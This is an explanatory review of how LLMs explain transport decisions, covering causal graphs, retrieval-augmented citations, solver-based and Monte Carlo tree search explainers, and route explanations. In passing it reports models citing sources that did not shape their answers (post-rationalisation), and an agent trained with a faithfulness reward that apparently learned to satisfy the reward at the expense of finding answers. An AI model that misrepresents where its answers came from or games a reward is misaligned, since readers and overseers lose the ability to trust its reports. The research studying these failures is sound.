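2. A statistical method called the PC algorithm drafts a causal graph. It starts with a link between every pair of variables and removes a link if the two are unrelated once others are held fixed. The developers rule out impossible arrows, such as one from traffic to weather.
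3. The software repeats this on 20 random resamples of the data and records how often each arrow appears.
4. A user asks a question in ordinary language, and the LLM converts it into a cause, a comparison, an outcome and any restrictions. The software rejects variables that are not in the data.
5. The program uses the graph to choose what to adjust for, then estimates the effect by regression.

The result is a "Causal Card" with the estimate, its margin of error, the adjustments, the support in the graph and any warnings, followed by a short explanation in plain language.

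In one case study, rain lowered traffic density at urban intersections during peak hours by an estimated 0.036 (95% interval 0.024 to 0.047). In another, peak hours raised density on highways in clear weather by 0.024, which is small given that the highway densities ran from 0 to 1.

The adjustments cast doubt on both estimates. The program adjusted for the total number of objects in view, but traffic density is a count of vehicles, which are among those objects. Suppose rain reduces the vehicles in view from 20 to 15. Comparing only rainy and clear windows with the same number of objects would remove most of the difference the analysis is supposed to measure.

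The program's adjustments probably removed part of the effect of peak hours on highway density. Median density was 0.50 in peak hours and 0.35 at other times, a raw difference about six times the estimated effect. Some of that difference may come from real confounders, but the program also adjusted for time of day, which largely determines whether an hour counts as peak.

The program reported an effect for both rain and peak hours, but the graphs had no direct arrow from either to traffic density. Rain on the camera could also hide vehicles. Treating neighbouring windows as independent probably makes the margins of error too narrow.

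A trained reader could spot several of these problems because a Causal Card lists the adjustments and the missing arrow, whereas an ordinary chatbot answer might have given only the conclusion. It is less clear that a busy planner would notice them, and Li and Ortiz have not yet tested the cards with practitioners. They present the system as a source of hypotheses for experts, which seems right.

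The LLM can still cause an error in step 4. If a resident asks whether more buses would bring more riders and the LLM selects route length as the cause, the software will accept it because that variable exists. The reader therefore has to compare the translated question with the original.

Here is what a card for the invented 200 routes could contain:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Does frequent service increase the chance of high ridership? |
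| Raw difference | 40 points |
| Adjusted for | Density |
| Adjusted difference | 10 points (95% interval from about −5 to 25) |
| Main assumption | Density influences service, and service does not influence density |
| Not measured | Car ownership, earlier ridership, reliability |

The interval includes zero, so even with 200 routes we can't rule out that frequency makes no difference here. A sentence based on the raw totals would also omit this uncertainty.

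### What a proposed causal graph still needs

An agency could also ask an LLM to draw the causal graph. LLMs encode a great deal of knowledge about how cities work, and Du and colleagues cite earlier research in which LLMs given only variable names inferred causal relationships better than statistical methods did. In *CausalDriveBench*, however, Claude Opus 4.6 drew a graph for each driving scene, and human reviewers had to correct 46% of the 3,189 usable graphs. Most corrections changed an object's causal status, typically from a cause to a distractor.

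In *Causal Discovery in the Era of Agents*, Zheng, Verma and colleagues (2026) argue that LLMs should never supply the arrows in a causal graph. An LLM's arrow might come from the data, a common belief in its training text, the wording of the prompt or a hallucination, and it is hard to tell which once the graph is finished. They would let an LLM summarise data, explain methods and suggest assumptions, while established algorithms draw the graph and a person approves anything that affects it, including small steps such as dropping a variable.

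*Reimagining Urban Science* (2025) proposes that LLM agents choose research questions, collect data, run causal analyses and write policy advice, with room for human judgement. It offers no evidence that such agents would identify causes correctly. Its review of the journal *Cities* found that none of the 219 studies using formal causal methods had published their code, so an agent relying on those studies would often be unable to repeat the analysis.

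The strict rule has a drawback, because data alone often can't show which of two variables affects the other, and someone has to supply background knowledge. An LLM's suggestion that car ownership affects ridership is as testable as a planner's. It should be labeled as an assumption until someone has checked it, which is compatible with most of what Zheng and colleagues recommend.

Suppose an LLM draws arrows from density to frequency, from density to ridership and from frequency to ridership. Because the graph links all three variables, it doesn't imply that any two are unrelated, so the table of 200 routes can't contradict it. A graph with the last arrow reversed would fit the table equally well. The agency would need data over time to see whether changes in service came before changes in ridership. It would also need to ask its schedulers how they set frequencies. If they use last season's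 passenger counts, the graph should include an arrow from earlier ridership to current frequency.

An experiment could avoid much of this uncertainty. The agency could choose at random which infrequent Sunday routes get more buses for six months. Density and earlier ridership would then differ between the two groups only by chance. Withdrawing buses at random would be much harder to justify to the people who depend on them, so a forecast of a cut's effects will probably have to rely on earlier cuts and on assumptions the board can read.

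## Tying explanations to documents with retrieval

A board can check an assumption more easily if it can see where the assumption came from. Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), one of the remedies in Da and colleagues' survey, gives the model passages it can cite. When an assistant cites the agency's service standard in its explanation of the Route 12 cut, a board member can check the explanation against the standard. That comparison can't show whether the standard influenced the recommendation.

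### From a folder of documents to a cited answer

*Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) describes the usual way to prepare the documents, which covers the first two steps here:

1. Software extracts the text of each document and splits it into chunks.
2. An embedding model turns each chunk into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. When someone asks a question, the software turns the question into numbers too and finds the closest chunks.
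4. It puts those chunks into the LLM's prompt with the question.
5. The LLM writes an answer, usually with citations.

In this basic version the LLM takes no part in the search, so it can't know what the search missed.

Splitting can separate a rule from the words that limit it. Suppose a table of bridge restrictions has the heading "Articulated buses" on one page and the row "Mill Bridge: not permitted" on the next. If the split falls between them, the second chunk looks like a ban on every bus. Software often overlaps neighbouring chunks to prevent this, but the overlap is short. With 1,000-character chunks that share 200 characters, the first chunk ends at character 1,000 and the second starts at about character 800, so a rule that ends at character 700 is never in the same chunk as an exception that starts at character 1,100.

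Russo, Bombini and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation to Support Railways Engineering Tasks*, used those chunk sizes in an assistant for engineers who consult European train-control specifications, one of which is 701 pages long. The assistant handled short tables well but did poorly with long ones and with questions whose answers depended on distant sections. The developers later stored each table as its own chunk with a caption and a short, manually written summary, but testers still had trouble with very long tables. The system leaves out diagrams.

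The search step ranks chunks by how close they are to the question, often using cosine similarity:

similarity = (q · d) ÷ (‖q‖ × ‖d‖)

Here q and d are the lists of numbers for the question and the chunk, and a score of 1 means they point in exactly the same direction. The formula doesn't account for whether a document is still in force. Route 12's timetables for 2024 and 2026 contain nearly the same words, so they would get nearly the same score, and the assistant could easily cite the superseded one. Its answer would then be wrong about next Sunday's bus even though it was grounded in a real document.

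A search can also return a rule for the wrong kind of vehicle or organisation. *Retrieval Augmented Generation-based Large Language Models* (Akbar, Uddin and colleagues, 2024) describes an assistant for laws on transport cybersecurity. When asked whether any states had passed cybersecurity laws for autonomous vehicles, the assistant answered that several had and gave two examples. One was a Colorado section that requires a study of such vehicles. The other was from Maryland's insurance code and covered cybersecurity incidents at carriers, but the answer never connected these incidents to vehicles.

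Labelling documents can prevent some of these errors. When Akbar and colleagues asked for a comparison of Florida with its neighbouring states, a version that searched each state's laws separately identified the right states, while a version that searched everything at once did not. A transit agency could label each chunk with the dates and vehicle classes it covers, then exclude chunks that don't apply before searching. Someone would have to keep those labels current. Akbar and colleagues' sample of Alabama law runs only to the end of the 2023 sessions, and they say they plan yearly updates.

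Even a good search may return conflicting chunks. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *TP-RAG*, gave LLMs tourists' routes from web pages to help them plan trips. One model planned best with six or seven of these routes and did worse with eight. Its plans most resembled the routes near the start of the prompt, although those were also the most relevant. An assistant that receives two timetables for Route 12 might likewise follow whichever comes first.

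A model can add material from its training to its answer. Sovrano and Bacchelli (2026), in *Illocutionary Explanation Planning for Source-Faithful Explanations in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models*, told models to answer programming questions from a textbook and to give a page reference for every statement. GPT-4o still recommended a tool that the textbook never mentions. Smaller models made a different error by relying too much on the retrieved passages. The search missed the few lines about one command, so these models wrongly answered that the command did not exist. Larger models usually avoided this mistake because they had learned the command in training.

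At the last step, a system can attach a real citation to an invented statement. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) traces such errors through chains of LLM agents that search, take notes and write a report. In one case, an agent invented a software procedure, complete with commands, and cited the product's real documentation. In another, the notes already contained an invented commitment, and the final report summarised them accurately, so checking the report against the notes found nothing wrong. An agency that uses such a chain has to compare the finished explanation with the original documents.

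### Scoring support claim by claim

To measure how well an explanation agrees with its sources, an evaluator splits it into separate claims, looks for support for each one, and divides the number of supported claims by the total. Suppose the assistant gives five claims for cutting Sunday service on Route 12:

| Claim | Cited passage | Supported? |
|---|---|---|
| Route 12 averages 11 boardings a trip on Sundays | Ridership report | Yes |
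| The Sunday standard is 15 boardings a trip | Service standards | Yes |
| The agency has to reduce weekend spending | Budget memo | Yes |
| Route 12 runs every two hours on Sundays | Current timetable | Yes |
| Most of its riders could take Route 21 instead | Route map | No |

The score is 4 ÷ 5, or 0.8. The map shows where Route 21 runs, but not where Route 12's riders are going.

This score counts every claim equally, although the unsupported one probably matters most to bus riders. Trivial details can also inflate it. If the assistant added five accurate ones, such as the colour of the route on the map, nine out of ten claims would have support and the score would rise to 0.9. Omissions don't lower the score. If several other routes had fewer riders than Route 12, the assistant could leave them out and still score 0.8.

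Evaluators must also decide what counts as support. *CITECHOICE* (2026) uses five labels: supports, partial, does not support, contradicts and unclear. If the ridership report covered only January, it would partly support the claim about 11 boardings. The score would then fall to 0.7 if partial support counts as half a point, or to 0.6 if it counts as zero.

Sovrano and Bacchelli automated this kind of scoring for six models. They asked the models 90 popular questions from the programming site Stack Overflow and compared the answers with three textbooks. Software broke each answer into clauses and counted a clause as adherent if its similarity to a textbook clause was above 0.7. Without retrieval, median adherence was 0%, even though the models answered the questions correctly. With ordinary RAG, the medians ranged from 22% for GPT-4o to 40% for GPT-3.5.

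These low figures don't mean that most of the answers were false, because a correct statement earns no credit if the textbook never makes the point or makes it in very different words. The measure can also give credit to a statement that the textbook doesn't support, if the wording is similar. For example, "Buses under 12 tonnes may cross" and "buses over 12 tonnes may cross" would probably count as a match.

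The researchers' remedy starts from the observation that an explanation usually answers more than one question. An assistant that explains the Route 12 cut may also explain what the service standard is and how the agency counts boardings. Ordinary RAG searches only for the main question, so the model fills in the rest from memory. Sovrano and Bacchelli's method, chain-of-illocution prompting, works like this:

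1. Before anyone asks anything, an LLM generates thousands of questions that the textbook answers.
2. For each user's question, software selects up to five related questions from that collection.
3. It retrieves passages for each of them, as well as for the original question.
4. The model receives all of these questions and passages and writes the explanation.

This raised adherence by an average of 34% in relative terms. The smaller Llama 3 model gained the most, 63.7%, with its median rising from 33.3% to 54.5%. That was the highest median of any model, but nearly half of its typical answer still had no close match in the textbook. GPT-4o's gain was not statistically significant.

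In the same study, 165 people rated answers from two of the models. They were about as satisfied with answers written without the textbook as with either kind of RAG answer. The researchers had removed the page references, and LLMs already answer such questions well. Still, the result suggests that readers can't tell from the prose alone whether an explanation is grounded.

### Two properties with one name

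Research on RAG often calls a score like the 0.8 above "faithfulness", meaning agreement with the sources. A high score therefore shows that an explanation is grounded, but not that it is faithful to the model's decision. Sovrano and Bacchelli make clear that they study traceability to sources, not the model's internal states. A vendor advertising a "95% faithful" assistant may not make this distinction, so a buyer should ask how the vendor measured it.

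For the Route 12 recommendation, the agency can measure faithfulness to the decision by removing things from the prompt. Suppose the manager's note about dropping Route 12 is in the prompt too, and the agency runs the assistant 50 times in each of four versions:

| What the assistant receives | Runs that cut Route 12 |
|---|---|
| Documents and note | 48 of 50 |
| Note only | 47 of 50 |
| Documents only | 4 of 50 |
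| Only a list of route names | 3 of 50 |

The assistant's recommendation is practically the same without the documents. When it has the documents but not the note (third row), it usually recommends cutting Route 30, which averages 7 boardings a trip. So although the documents support four of the five claims about Route 12, they did not lead the assistant to recommend cutting it.

The agency should also check for other copies of the evidence. If the note repeated the ridership figure, the assistant would still have that figure after the agency removed the ridership report. *Why Neighborhoods Matter* (2026) describes a useful control for cases where the assistant retrieves many passages, which is to compare removing the cited evidence with removing the same amount of uncited evidence. This control matters because losing any information can disrupt an answer. If both removals change the recommendation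 equally often, the citations don't identify the passages that mattered.

A case study in *ProvenAI* (2026) shows that the documents a model cites can differ from those that influence its answer. A model correctly answered that the film directors Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood were both American, and it cited exactly the two documents that the test's creators had marked as evidence. The researchers then removed documents one at a time. One of the cited documents had little influence, while removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or the citations. The original response would have received a perfect score on an ordinary citation check, although this is a single example.

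### Citations attached to a finished answer

A citation implies that the statement came from the cited passage. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) defines a citation as correct if the passage supports the statement, and as faithful only if the passage also influenced the statement. If a model draws on its training to state that Berlin is the capital of Germany, then searches for a passage that agrees, its citation is correct but unfaithful. Wallat and colleagues call this post-rationalisation. Some systems are designed to work this way, writing the whole answer first and adding citations in a separate search.

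Even a faithful citation accounts only for the statement it is attached to. The figure of 11 boardings a trip almost certainly came from the ridership report, since the assistant could hardly have guessed it. That citation would be faithful in Wallat and colleagues' sense, even though the assistant did not use the report to choose Route 12.

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalisation in Command R+, a model trained to cite sources. They copied a few words from one of the model's answers into a passage unrelated to the claim, then asked the question again. When the passage came from a random document, the model cited it in 12% of cases. The rate was 57% for passages the model had judged relevant but not cited, and 55% for passages it had cited for something else.

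The 55% figure is hard to interpret because the model had already cited those passages before anyone altered them. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test with a control. In a comparable set of cases, the model cited the altered passage up to 90% of the time, but it had cited all of those passages before the alteration, so the pasted words added no citations. For passages the model had not cited before, the control rate was zero, and the altered passage gained a citation for 13% of claims across three question sets based on Wikipedia and 3% on a fourth set based on web pages.

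In one example, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about Ledger. When the researchers pasted "Heath Ledger plays the" into a summary of a Batman cartoon, the model gave the same answer but cited the cartoon summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt. This is good evidence that the model sometimes chooses citations by matching words, but weaker evidence about where the answer came from, which could have been the article, the model's memory or both.

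Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested more directly where a model's answers come from. They found a figure, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, changed it everywhere in the passages, and asked again. The answer came from the passages if it gave the new figure and from the model's memory if it kept the old one. For six small models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims with a clear result came from memory. In the four largest, at least 89% of the claims from memory still carried a citation.

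These rates depend on how implausible the new figure looks. The larger of two Qwen models relied on memory for 8.5% of claims when the researchers moved a date by 2 to 5 years, and for 17.6% when they moved it by 120 to 200 years. Relying on memory is arguably the better response to an absurd date. In about a quarter of its answers, the same model reported the changed figure but added that the source seemed to be wrong, which is what a planner would want from an assistant that finds a misprint in a timetable. Small editing mistakes can also distort the measurement. An early version left the original figure in the passages' titles, and correcting this roughly halved the rates.

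Abbas and colleagues found that an automated support checker did no better than chance at identifying the claims a model made from memory. Their explanation, that a model answering from memory picks a citation that agrees with it, is convincing for everyday use but can't explain this result. If an assistant remembers that the standard is 15 boardings and cites a passage that gives 15, comparing the two can't reveal that the claim came from memory. In this study, however, the researchers had removed the old figure from every passage, so the checker was given the contradiction and still missed it. For one model, the cited passage contained the claimed figure for none of the 35 claims from memory and for 96.5% of the other cited claims, so a simple text search would have separated them.

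An agency should therefore use ordinary code to check that each number in an explanation appears in the cited passage. To test whether the assistant uses its documents, the agency can change the Sunday standard from 15 boardings to 10 throughout them and ask about Route 12 again. The route has 11 boardings a trip, so it would now meet the standard. If the assistant still describes the route as below standard, it is not using the passage it cites.

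### Paying models to agree with their sources

In one study, training a model with rewards for correct final answers did not noticeably reduce this problem. Khan and Bhuyan compared their Qwen model with three search agents that other researchers had trained from it in this way. The agents followed the pasted words about as often as the original model, and one did so slightly more often. The study could have detected a difference of about 7 percentage points, so a large improvement is unlikely.

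Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, rewarded the reasoning as well. Their agent alternates between writing reasoning, searching and reading the results, and they check it at three points:

- whether each search follows from the reasoning before it
- whether the reasoning after a search uses what the search found
- whether the final answer appears in the last piece of reasoning

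Models trained only on correct answers were the worst at using their search results. Adding a reward for using the results raised the share of reasoning that agreed with them from 61% to 70%, averaged over seven question sets, and accuracy rose slightly, from 43.1% to 44.7%. When the researchers applied the reward from the start of training, agreement reached 77% but accuracy was only 43.3%. They think the model learned to satisfy the reward at the expense of finding answers, and they now introduce the reward gradually.

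The gain is useful because a reader can follow reasoning that matches its sources. But the reward comes from another model that compares two pieces of text, so an agent could earn it by accurately summarising a passage and then giving an answer it already knew. To find out whether this happens, someone would have to change the passages given to the trained agent and see whether its answers change.

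### Tests of transport document assistants

Developers of transport systems have mostly tested whether retrieval works and whether the answers are good. Akbar and colleagues' legal assistant and Russo and colleagues' railway assistant answer questions from official texts, and Ni and colleagues' benchmark covers trip planning. *Developing an AI Assistant for Knowledge Management and Workforce Training* (Amaram, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built for staff at US state transport departments.

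| System | What it searches | What the test measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Akbar and colleagues | 1,795 legal documents | Agreement with reference answers, on a scale where higher is better | 0.73 with retrieval, 0.65 for GPT-3.5 alone |
| Russo and colleagues | Three train-control specifications | Ratings from five testers | Top ratings rose from 23% to 62% over three releases |
| Amaram and colleagues | Over 500 technical documents | Whether the right passage was among the top three | 94.4% |
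| Ni and colleagues | Tourists' routes from web pages | Quality of GPT-4o's plans | Coverage of popular attractions rose from 51% to 58%, invalid places from 0.3% to 2.1% |

Retrieval clearly helped Akbar and colleagues' assistant, which used a version of GPT-3.5 and scored slightly higher than the newer GPT-4o without retrieval (0.71). But the score measures agreement with a reference answer, which is weak evidence that the citations are correct. An answer could score well while citing the wrong state's law, which would mislead a lawyer who relied on the citation.

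The railway ratings come closer to real use, because the testers could consult the specifications and the interface displays the retrieved chunks next to each answer. The share of answers with the lowest rating fell from 44% to 15%, but 15% is still a lot for engineers working on train safety. The cause of the improvement is unclear, because the last release changed both the LLM and how the system handled tables, and the study had no other system for comparison.

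Amaram and colleagues' 94.4% measures how often the search finds the right passage. The final answer can't rest on the right passage more often than that, and it may do so less often. Their system also uses a vision model to describe charts in words, and it searches those descriptions. If the model misreads a chart, an answer can match the description and still be wrong about the pavement, so a reviewer should check the original chart.

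Ni and colleagues found that retrieval can improve one part of an answer and make another worse. They scored the plans but not any explanation of them. The plans also leave out transport between attractions, so the results don't show whether an LLM would read a bus timetable correctly.

Some systems use retrieval for other purposes. *ChatPlanner* (2026), which plans public transport trips, retrieves examples of how people express their preferences. These examples help it interpret vague requests, but they aren't evidence that a particular bus runs. *Large Language Model-Assisted Preparation of Transportation Management Plans* (2026) instead trains models on past plans from Wisconsin so that they learn the usual terms and structure. This training doesn't give a reviewer a source passage to check, and the models may copy a sentence that was right for an earlier project into a plan for a different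 road.

The legal, railway and trip-planning tests all scored the output, but none changed a source to see whether the output changed with it. The railway team could add such a test with little extra work, because its engineers have already written nearly 70 questions with answers and marked the text in the specifications that supports each answer. Changing a figure in that text, and everywhere else it appears, would show how many answers depend on the specification and whether the assistant is likely to update its answers when the real specification changes.

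## Explaining a route or dispatch from the planner's own computation

An optimiser or search algorithm leaves a record of how it reached its answer, unlike an LLM that answers from documents. When the algorithm makes the decision and an LLM only describes it, an engineer can check the description against the recorded costs, limits and rejected options.

Suppose the scheduling program that dropped Route 12 from the Sunday timetable had four drivers available for up to eight hours each, or 32 driver-hours in total. The agency requires the program to keep all its other routes, which need 28 driver-hours, and adding Route 12's 6 would bring the total to 34. The program doesn't use ridership data, so an accurate explanation of the cut would be that the agency is two driver-hours short.

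### Asking a solver "why not?"

Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint Reasoning and Large Language Models Join Forces*, automate the search for this kind of answer. They warn that an LLM working alone may call an alternative impossible when it isn't, or refer vaguely to constraints without identifying them. Their method leaves the reasoning to the solver:

1. It turns a question such as "Why doesn't Route 12 run?" into a requirement that Route 12 runs.
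2. It looks for a timetable that meets this requirement and is at least as good as the original.
3. If there is none, the solver finds a minimal set of conflicting requirements. Dropping any one of them would remove the conflict.
4. Templates turn each requirement into a phrase and link related ones in a graph.
5. An LLM writes the explanation from the graph.

For Route 12, the set would contain four conditions: Route 12 runs, the other routes run, four drivers are available, and no shift exceeds eight hours. It would not include the number of buses if the agency has plenty.

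Lera-Leri and colleagues tested the method on project schedules and university degree plans, not on transport. LLMs that received the graph gave more of the relevant reasons and made fewer errors than LLMs that did not.

One problem can contain several minimal conflicts. Suppose running Route 12 would exceed both the available driver-hours and the weekend budget. An explanation that lists only the driver-hours is true, but adding a fifth driver would not bring the bus back. To find that out, the agency has to add the driver to the program's input and run it again.

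### One passenger and three vehicles

A dispatcher has a harder problem, because the best choice depends on requests that nobody has made yet. An, Baier and colleagues (2024), in *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic*, study this problem in paratransit, which provides shared rides for people who cannot use regular buses. When a passenger requests a trip, the planner assigns it to one of three vehicles, here called blue, green and red, each of which already has a list of stops. The planner inserts the new pick-up and drop-off where they add the least travel time, without exceeding the vehicle's capacity or keeping any passenger on board longer than a set maximum.

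The nearest vehicle may be a poor choice if taking this trip makes it late for others. Monte Carlo tree search estimates such effects by repeating four steps:

1. Choose a vehicle to try.
2. Draw a likely next request from a model of demand, and record the new situation.
3. Play out further requests and assignments quickly, often with random choices, and score the result.
4. Add the score to the record of every choice that led there.

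The score combines the share of requests served with the punctuality of pick-ups and drop-offs, using weights the designers choose. The record branches like a tree because each assignment can lead to different requests, and each request can lead to different assignments.

The search doesn't try every vehicle equally often. A common rule picks the one with the highest priority:

priority = average score + c × √(ln N ÷ n)

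Here N is the number of simulations so far, n is the number that began with this vehicle, and c controls how much the search explores. With c = 1 and invented scores, the record after 150 simulations might be:

| Vehicle | Simulations | Average score | Exploration bonus | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue | 100 | 0.80 | 0.22 | 1.02 |
| Green | 35 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| Red | 15 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 1.03 |

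Red gets the next simulation even though it has the lowest average, because the search has the least information about it. If time runs out now, the planner recommends blue.

"Blue did best on average in the simulations" is a faithful explanation, because the planner chose by comparing those averages. But the planner ran few simulations of the options it rejected. Only 15 began with red, so a dispatcher who asks about red may need the planner to run more.

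### From a dispatcher's question to a search of the tree

The 2024 explainer by An and colleagues used fixed templates for both questions and answers. Its successor, LogiEx, uses LLMs to interpret free-form questions and write the replies. An, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Combining LLMs with Logic-Based Framework to Explain MCTS*, describe how it works:

1. **Classify.** An LLM decides whether the question is about a particular plan or about the planner in general. For questions about a plan, it also picks one of 26 types. General questions go to a retrieval system with about 3,000 words of background.
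2. **Translate.** An LLM receives examples of that type of question with the matching logic, and writes a logical statement for the new question.
3. **Evaluate.** Ordinary code checks the statement against the search tree. It may read one value, average many values, or compare two branches.
4. **Write.** An LLM receives the question and the results, and writes the answer.

If a dispatcher asks whether the passenger will arrive late, the statement could be:

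AG (estimated drop-off ≤ requested drop-off + allowed margin)

This notation is computation tree logic. A means "on every branch" and G means "at every point along the branch", so one late arrival anywhere in the tree makes the statement false. "False" alone would not help a dispatcher much, so the explainer also measures how often the passenger is late and by how much.

In a sample answer from the 2024 version, the passenger wants to arrive by 5:33 pm, and the planner has simulated about 150 possible futures. According to the answer, the delay averages 23 minutes, with a range of 19 to 27, because the vehicle will probably make about four other stops first. The vehicle misses the requested time in about 10% of cases.

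A dispatcher could easily misread this explanation. The 23 minutes is an average over only the late cases, so if the passenger is on time in the other 90%, the average delay over all cases is 2.3 minutes. The 10% is also not quite a probability, because the tree includes later assignments that the planner tried out but would not make. In a survey, 82 people rated these explanations above a map and a picture of the search tree. The ratings covered things like whether people felt they understood, so they can't show how many misread the 23 minutes.

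### What the 620-question test measured

To test LogiEx, An and colleagues wrote 620 questions, each with the correct evidence, the correct logic and a reference answer, and ran each question three times. They scored the answers with two automatic measures:

| System | FactCC, first attempt | FactCC, three attempts | BERTScore, first attempt | BERTScore, three attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 alone | 25.77% | 34.62% | 6.15% | 12.31% |
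| LogiEx with Llama 3.1 | 67.88% | 83.27% | 86.54% | 97.50% |
| GPT-4o alone | 42.31% | 51.15% | 40.00% | 55.77% |
| LogiEx with GPT | 72.12% | 81.35% | 88.46% | 94.81% |

FactCC is a small language model designed for summaries that judges whether one text is factually consistent with another. BERTScore measures how similar the words of two texts are in meaning. The paper doesn't explain what score counts as a pass or what "three attempts" means, though the phrase presumably means that at least one of the three passed.

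Both measures compare texts with each other and don't check them against the planner. Like the similarity score that Sovrano and Bacchelli used, BERTScore can give a high score to two sentences with opposite meanings, which may be why LogiEx passes on BERTScore more often than on FactCC. Because the reference answers are based on the correct evidence, passing FactCC is some indirect evidence that an explanation is faithful to the search, but the judge can be wrong.

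All the percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 520, which is 20 questions for each of the 26 types, so the results probably leave out 100 general questions. If so, LogiEx with GPT succeeded on the first attempt for 375 questions and failed for 145.

The gain over GPT-4o is large, but its cause is unclear because the paper doesn't describe what search information the basic models were given. A model without the scores could only guess them, so much of the improvement may come from access to the scores rather than from the logic. The paper's text also names GPT-4 as the model inside LogiEx, so the GPT rows may compare systems built on different models.

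More than one in four first answers still failed. The LLM may have misclassified the question, written the wrong logic or misreported a correct result, or FactCC may have rejected a good answer. The test doesn't separate these causes, although An and colleagues had the correct logic for every question and could have scored the LLM's translation into logic separately. Newer LLMs would probably fail less often. Running the question three times helps only if the dispatcher can tell which answer is right, so the interface should show the logical statement and the computed figures next to the text.

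### Dropping the templates

An expert has to write LogiEx's question types, variables and scoring functions, and may have to redo some of them even after a small change to the planning problem. In *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026) let an LLM work from the saved search tree without any formal logic.

The LLM first identifies the type of question and the situation, action or sequence of actions it concerns. Hand-written rules then check whether the tree holds enough evidence to answer it. If it doesn't, the planner runs more simulations from the relevant point. Finally, the LLM writes an answer from the visit counts, average values and risks. The method should be easier to adapt from paratransit to other planning problems, and it accepts questions about whole sequences of actions. But no model checker checks whether a claim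 holds throughout the tree, so the LLM has to draw the right conclusion from the statistics itself.

Lu and colleagues tested this on 21 handwritten questions about FrozenLake, a small grid game in which an agent crosses slippery ice without falling into holes. The LLM identified the right question type for 18 questions and the right action for 15. For all 21, the rules correctly determined whether the tree could answer the question. Fifteen of the final answers included all the key facts, but with so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 90%.

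That check only looks for whether a fact appears, which guarantees little about the rest of the explanation, as the paper's own example shows. Asked why the agent moved left, the LLM correctly wrote that left had the highest average value, −0.733. It then wrote that the agent rejected moving down because of a high risk of 34.1%, but a few lines later it put the risk at 78.4% for moving down and 58.4% for moving left. If 34.1% is right, moving down was less risky than moving left, and the stated reason is backwards. The answer also leaves out the fourth option, moving up. Lu and colleagues point out this omission but don't mention the conflicting figures.

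The paper describes these results as preliminary. The method shows promise for exploring what a planner did, but a dispatcher would need something closer to LogiEx's exact evaluation. The two approaches could also be combined, with an LLM generating a logical statement for an unfamiliar question and ordinary code evaluating it.

### Why today's route is different

Explaining a route is a narrower problem that has an exact answer. When a navigation app sends a driver on an unusual route, thousands of roads may have traffic, and the driver wants to know which delays mattered. In *Why is My Route Different Today?*, Schild, Gollapudi and colleagues (2025) look for a small set of delays that would make the recommended route the fastest even if all other traffic disappeared.

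Here is an invented example, in minutes:

| Route | Without traffic | Today |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 20 | 35 |
| Motorway | 26 | 28 |
| Old road | 30 | 33 |

The app recommends the motorway. The bridge route has 15 minutes of delay: 12 on the bridge, 2 on the road before it and 1 on the road after it. Without traffic, the motorway would be 6 minutes slower than the bridge route, so the explanation has to account for 6 minutes of delay. Half of the bridge's delay is enough, while the other two roads have only 3 minutes between them. The delay on the old road is irrelevant because that route was already slower.

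The algorithm finds such a set by solving:

minimise Σ τₑ (wₑ − ℓₑ)

For each road e, ℓₑ is the travel time without traffic and wₑ is the time used in the explanation, which can't exceed today's time, uₑ. The recommended route must be at least as fast as every other route when each road takes time wₑ. Each minute of delay included in the explanation is multiplied by a weight, τₑ. In one version, τₑ is 1 ÷ (uₑ − ℓₑ), so a road's full delay counts as 1. Half the bridge's delay then counts as 0.5, while the full delay on the two smaller roads plus a quarter of the bridge's delay counts as 2.25.

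The method also tends to cite a shared bottleneck instead of a long list of streets. If many roads lead to one bridge, naming the bridge gives a simpler explanation than naming each approach. For a Seattle example, Schild and colleagues phrase the resulting explanation as "Due to heavy traffic on the Route 520 bridge, take I-90 instead."

They tested the algorithm with simulated closures and delays on the road networks of Washington State and Baden-Württemberg in Germany. In scenarios with up to nine closures and extra traffic everywhere else, the explanation contained only closed roads for 93.5% to 100% of trips, depending on the set of trips. A simpler method, which collects every delay along the usual route and its alternatives, always included irrelevant traffic. On a reduced map, the new algorithm took about 50 milliseconds per trip.

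The listed delays are mathematically guaranteed to be enough to justify the route, but they may not be necessary. If the road before the bridge had a delay of 10 minutes instead of 2, the algorithm would still choose the bridge as the explanation. But if the bridge cleared, the bridge route would take 31 minutes, and the app would still recommend the motorway at 28. A driver who reads "because of traffic on the bridge" would reasonably expect the usual route to return once that traffic had gone. An app could check whether it would by recalculating the route without the listed delays.

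The algorithm produces only a list of roads. Schild and colleagues suggest that an LLM could put the list into prose, but a fixed sentence with the road's name filled in would often be enough, and it would avoid the risk of an LLM inventing an accident.

### Preferences from an LLM, journeys from a router

An LLM can also turn a traveller's request into instructions for a standard router. *ChatPlanner* does this for public transport in London. Its LLM extracts the origin, destination and arrival time, and scores the importance of accessibility, crowding, safety and sightseeing from 0 to 1. The system keeps at most two preferences, each scoring 0.6 or more. A timetable search then compares journeys on these preferences, travel time and number of changes, and finds those for which no alternative is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one.

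Keeping the LLM out of the search makes the routes much more reliable. On 45 simple requests, 99% of *ChatPlanner*'s routes were feasible, compared with 35% for GPT-5 when it used online maps and wrote up the results itself. GPT-5 recommended buses that don't serve the journey, and gave a travel time of 23 minutes for a trip that takes at least 81. It is an older model, and current ones probably use such tools better.

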